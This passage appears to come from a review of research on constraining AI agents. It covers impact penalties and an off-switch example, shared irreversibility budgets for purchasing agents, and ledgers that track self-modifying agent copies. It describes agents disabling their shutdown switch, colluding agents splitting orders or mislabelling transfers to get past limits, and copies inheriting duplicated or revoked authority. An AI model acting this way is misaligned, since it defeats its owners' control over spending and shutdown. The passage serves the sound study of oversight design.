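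Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken in the baseline.

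Comparing each step with doing nothing avoided both problems in these tests, but it can miss delayed effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown without being penalized.

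In their example, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only other goal is to stay on. An agent that disables the switch at the first step gets a penalty of 1, because if it had waited, it could still have disabled the switch at the second. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor, or 250 at the value of 0.996 used in their experiments. One version of their agent failed the off-switch test for this reason. Both papers suggest simulating several further steps of inaction, which requires a good model of the world.

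Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would ignore smaller harms that the crash would have caused anyway.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of Turner and colleagues' penalty as the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. As with the TRUST gate for self-improving agents, this limits the rate but not the total.

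The starting state is a sensible baseline for the assistant's tools because only the assistant adds tools to itself. It would be a poor baseline for the office's shared spreadsheets, which colleagues edit all day.

### Fifty buying agents and one budget

A group of agents can exceed a limit even when each acts only once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per purchase, within a limit on how often it buys. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, meaning money it could not recover by reversing the purchases. An alert about rising prices then gives every agent a good reason to buy at the same time.

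With only individual limits, exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With a shared budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded it. The table shows exposure as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance, which stayed the same as the number of agents grew:

| Number of agents | Individual limits | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
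| **50** | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| **200** | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| **1,000** | 48 | About 0.48 |

The middle column is expected, because the total must rise if more agents buy and nobody counts it. The more useful results are about how to run the shared budget and what happens when its prices are wrong.

For each purchase, the system charges the budget for the loss likely to remain after refunds and cancellations. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase on average. The charge is 52% of the price, which covers the loss on 95% of purchases. A $50,000 purchase therefore uses $26,000 of the budget. Nine such purchases use $234,000, and the system denies a tenth because it would bring the total to $260,000. A full budget covers purchases worth about $481,000, on which the average loss is about $120,000, so exposure settles near 0.48 of the tolerance.

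Software outside the agents handles each purchase as follows:

1. It calculates the charge, without relying on the agent's own description.
2. It checks that the charge fits within the remaining budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company.
3. If the charge fits all three, it reserves that amount in each. Otherwise it denies the purchase.
4. When the purchase goes through, it records the reserved amount as spent. If the agent cancels, it releases the reservation.

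The second and third steps must happen as one operation. Otherwise, two agents could both see the last $26,000 and both reserve it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this kind of error in agents sharing a budget for language model calls. With an unprotected counter, the agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with any of three properly protected versions, including a simple counter that only one agent could use at a time.

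Khan also collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending in real use, including one in which a coding agent cost its user $235 in four days. The collection shows that overspending recurs across many projects, but it doesn't measure how common overspending is, because Khan searched for failures.

### Split orders and late alarms

An attacker might try to get around a purchase limit by splitting a large order into small ones. In one test, colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual limit. Individual limits let the full amount through, while a shared budget let through $459,000. Making the pieces smaller didn't help the agents get around the shared budget, because the charges for the pieces add up to the charge for the whole. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

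A simpler alternative is a circuit breaker, which stops all buying once observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss reports instantly, and at 2.2 times when reports arrived fifty time steps late. The surge lasted fifty steps, so with that delay the agents had finished most of their buying before the breaker reacted.

Reserving from the shared budget first is safer but blocks useful work. The shared budget allowed only 14% of the purchases during the surge, and afterwards even routine purchases had to wait until the budget reset. A supervisor who could grant a limited number of exceptions could restore 93% of that later activity, but this would add $75,000 of exposure recorded as approved.

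Resetting the budget brings back some of the original problem. When an attacker spread a series of purchases over three budget periods, 72% got through. The office assistant's limit of one tool a week had the same weakness.

### When charges are wrong or losses occur together

A shared budget limits the sum of the charges, which may differ from the sum of the losses. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance even though the budget appeared to be working. When they made the charges four times too high, the system allowed only 5% of the proposed spending. Charges that are too high are easier to notice and correct than charges that are too low, so it seems better to err on the high side when in doubt.

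Wrong labels can do more damage. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The proposed remedy is to have the software identify each action's type from the tool, the service it contacts and the eventual receipt. An unrecognised action gets the highest charge that could apply.

Losses that occur together are harder to price, because the event that makes every agent buy may also make refunds scarce. When average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the surge, 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance. At that recovery rate, purchases worth $481,000 would result in a loss of about $361,000, although the total in the budget's records would still be within $250,000. Raising the charges during the surge helped only if the system detected the surge almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a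 delay of ten was no better than no detector.

Part of the problem is that adding high estimates for each purchase does not give an equally safe estimate for the total. Suppose each of two independent purchases has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. An estimate of zero loss covers at least 95% of outcomes for each purchase alone. But the chance that at least one loses money is about 7.8%, so an estimate of zero no longer covers 95% of outcomes for the pair. The paper notes that another risk measure, expected shortfall, avoids this fault. It would still need realistic information about which losses occur together.

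Agents facing the same situation often act alike. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, agents that met the same planted instruction while working on different tasks took the same kind of outside action 84% of the time on average. This supports the assumption of a shared trigger, but doesn't show that the simulation's amounts or recovery rates are realistic. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider the main open problem to be cautious pricing that accounts for related losses.

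### Agents that create more agents

A budget for probabilities can handle related harms if each estimate takes into account everything already known. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, applies such a budget to agents that create helpers, which may create helpers of their own. Helpers can work freely in a sandbox where they cannot cause the harm in question. The system charges the shared budget only when one of them receives the power to do something irreversible. Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th such grant causes a catastrophe. The system must choose a charge aᵢ such that:

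P(Hᵢ | everything known before the grant) ≤ aᵢ

If the risks charged to the budget never total more than 5%, the chance of any catastrophe is at most 5%. The proof adds the probabilities, much as simple composition adds privacy losses in differential privacy, so it holds even if the harms aren't independent. A parent agent can divide its budget among its helpers, but it can't give each of them a copy of the whole budget.

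The condition on each charge is hard to meet. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half cause harm 2% of the time. A monitor that rates every request at 1% is right on average. But if a parent agent forwards only the riskier requests, the true risk of each is 2%. Wang doesn't give a method for making estimates that stay valid after this kind of selection.

Charging only for grants of power lets an agent search more widely for good options. In a simulation with a 5% budget and a 1% charge, a parent charged for every new helper could compare at most five candidates. When the parent was charged only for the helper it chose, the best number to compare was fourteen, and the average result rose by about 6%.

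Wang also examines what happens without a shared budget, using a simplified model in which agents fail independently and can keep creating helpers forever. Each agent with the power to act has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each creates an average of 0.6 other agents with that power, the chance that the first agent or any of its descendants causes a catastrophe is 1.2%. The chance rises to 9.7% if the average is one and 51.9% if it is 1.4.

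In the last case, making each agent 500 times safer only reduces the overall chance of failure to 51.1%. That is the probability that the tree grows forever, and an endless tree will eventually produce a failure. A real system stops at some point, so these figures do not predict its risk, but they show that making each agent safer can achieve very little if the number of agents with power to act keeps growing.

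### Copies that inherit the same grant

An agent that changes its own code can create a similar problem by making copies of itself. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and run as one process. It creates two modified versions that each pass the usual checks. If each inherits the original agent's permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run as two processes.

The paper gives six cases in which a check of one version at a time finds nothing wrong:

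| Case | What a separate check accepts | What goes wrong overall |
|---|---|---|
| **Duplicated budget** | Each copy stays within the original limit | Together the copies spend it twice |
| **Joined abilities** | One copy may read sensitive data and another may contact outsiders | Together they can do something no grant allowed |
| **Surviving descendant** | An offline copy returns with a credential that was once valid | The credential depends on an ancestor's authority, which the owner has revoked |
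| **Overlapping versions** | A new version starts, but a crash delays stopping the old one | Both can act at the same time |
| **Restored authority** | An old version returns with its original files and approval | It regains budget that it had already spent |
| **Self-certification** | Several certifiers approve a new version | That version controls all of them |

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside the agents that records every version, its parent and what it has spent. The ledger treats a version's authority separately from its code, so copying the code doesn't copy the grant. For each original grant, it maintains this rule:

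amount already spent + amounts left to all active versions ≤ original grant

Suppose the original version has spent 25 of its 100 units when it splits in two. The ledger stops the original version and divides the remaining 75 units between its successors, 45 to the first and 30 to the second. If the first successor spends 20, it has 25 left. The 45 units spent so far and the 25 and 30 still unspent add up to 100. If the owner then replaces the first successor with the original code, the restored version receives at most 25 units, although the same code once had 100.

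### Replacement, forking, revocation and rollback

To replace a version, the ledger stops the old one and starts the new one in a single operation, so the two never hold active authority at once. The new version can receive at most what the old one has left. While the ledger holds a reservation for this transfer, the old version can't make new charges.

A fork works the same way but has two or more successors, and the original must stop. In the version Zhu and Wang built, only one successor can receive each type of permission, so if one may send email, the others may not. This prevents duplication but rules out some useful arrangements, such as two copies that both answer suppliers.

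If one copy has permission to read data and another has permission to send it, the two can still work together. The design therefore requires a single version's grant to cover each complete effect, including the data's source and destination. The ledger can check this only if it receives an accurate description of where the data came from. The test system used simple labels for effects, so it offers little evidence that this part of the design would work with real data.

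Revocation relies on a list of ancestors in each version's record. When the owner revokes an ancestor, the ledger refuses any new action by a version with that ancestor on its list. The ledger doesn't need to find every copy first, because it refuses an offline copy when that copy next tries to act.

Work that an agent has already passed to other systems needs to be handled separately. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a cancelled agent may have left a message in a queue or a reservation with an outside service. Even after the owner cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit, another program may still pick up the message and complete the action.

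The paper's solution is to stop issuing new authority, block the old authority at every service involved and account for messages still in transit. If any service can't supply the necessary evidence, the result is "indeterminate". If one of a program's two owners revokes their authority, the program may continue only under the other owner's authority. In the paper's tests, an already scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and also when the old authority was retired but not blocked at the service. Retiring the authority and blocking it at the service stopped the action.

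A rollback gives the restored code a new identity and requires a new approval. It does not bring back spent units, used approvals or revoked authority. An owner who wants to give an agent more must issue a new grant from outside its family of versions, after all active versions have stopped.

A permanent ceiling on the whole population also limits how much the active versions can hold at any time, even after a new grant. But the spending count resets to zero with each grant. Ten successive grants of 100 units could therefore allow 1,000 units of spending without contradicting the theorem, so someone still has to track how many grants the owner issues.

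### What the theorem assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that the spending rule holds after every sequence of permitted operations. Spending moves units from "left" to "spent" without changing the sum. Replacing or forking a version can only keep the sum the same or reduce it, and so can stopping one. The proof is another induction, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting its ten premises:

- **Control of actions:** Every protected action passes through the ledger's checks, and the description of its effects leaves out nothing that matters to the policy.
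- **Reliable records:** Identities and approvals are authentic, nobody can rewrite past entries, and the ledger knows the parent of every version.
- **Correct operations:** Changes happen completely or not at all, transfers stay within the available amounts, and repeating a request doesn't repeat its effect.
- **Independent control:** At least one certifier is outside the new version's control, and every relevant operation checks for revoked ancestors.

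The premise that the ledger accepts only transfers that respect the limits comes close to assuming the result. The theorem is still useful because it shows that these checks are enough to enforce the limits through any number of forks and rollbacks. Like any monitor, the ledger can't count actions that bypass it.

### What 32 test decisions show

Zhu and Wang tested their system on 32 cases they had specified in advance. Twenty-four cases pair each of six things that might change, such as the code, the model or the memory policy, with each of four kinds of change. A change might leave the agent's authority the same, reduce it, expand it or bypass a control. The other eight cases cover replacement, fresh grants and attacks such as duplicated budgets and reused approvals. The system correctly allowed 14 changes and denied 18.

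The tests show that the software follows its rules on these cases, but not that it can recognise a dangerous change, because each case states what the change does. Zhu and Wang ran all the cases through two interfaces, but both used the same ledger, so the 64 matches are not 64 independent successes.

They also compared the system with simplified versions of other approaches. Accepting every change gives the right answer in 14 cases, and rejecting every change gives it in 18. Setting a separate ceiling for each version gives the right answer in 29, so only three cases distinguish it from the full design. Those three cover the duplicated budget and authority inherited from an earlier version, the problems the ledger is meant to solve. A larger set of such cases would be a better test.

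In more demanding tests, the researchers stopped the program at 16 points while it was replacing one version with another. After restarting, it was in the complete earlier state in 12 cases and the complete later state in the other four. Exactly one version was active after every restart. These tests used one machine, so they don't show what would happen if several machines lost contact with one another.

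Zhu and Wang also tried the ledger with code from two public systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. They used that system's editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, then started the modified agent as a new process. The ledger let the new version act and refused the old one. They did not run the system's own repeated self-modification process, so the test doesn't show how the ledger would perform with an agent that writes its own changes and creates many descendants.
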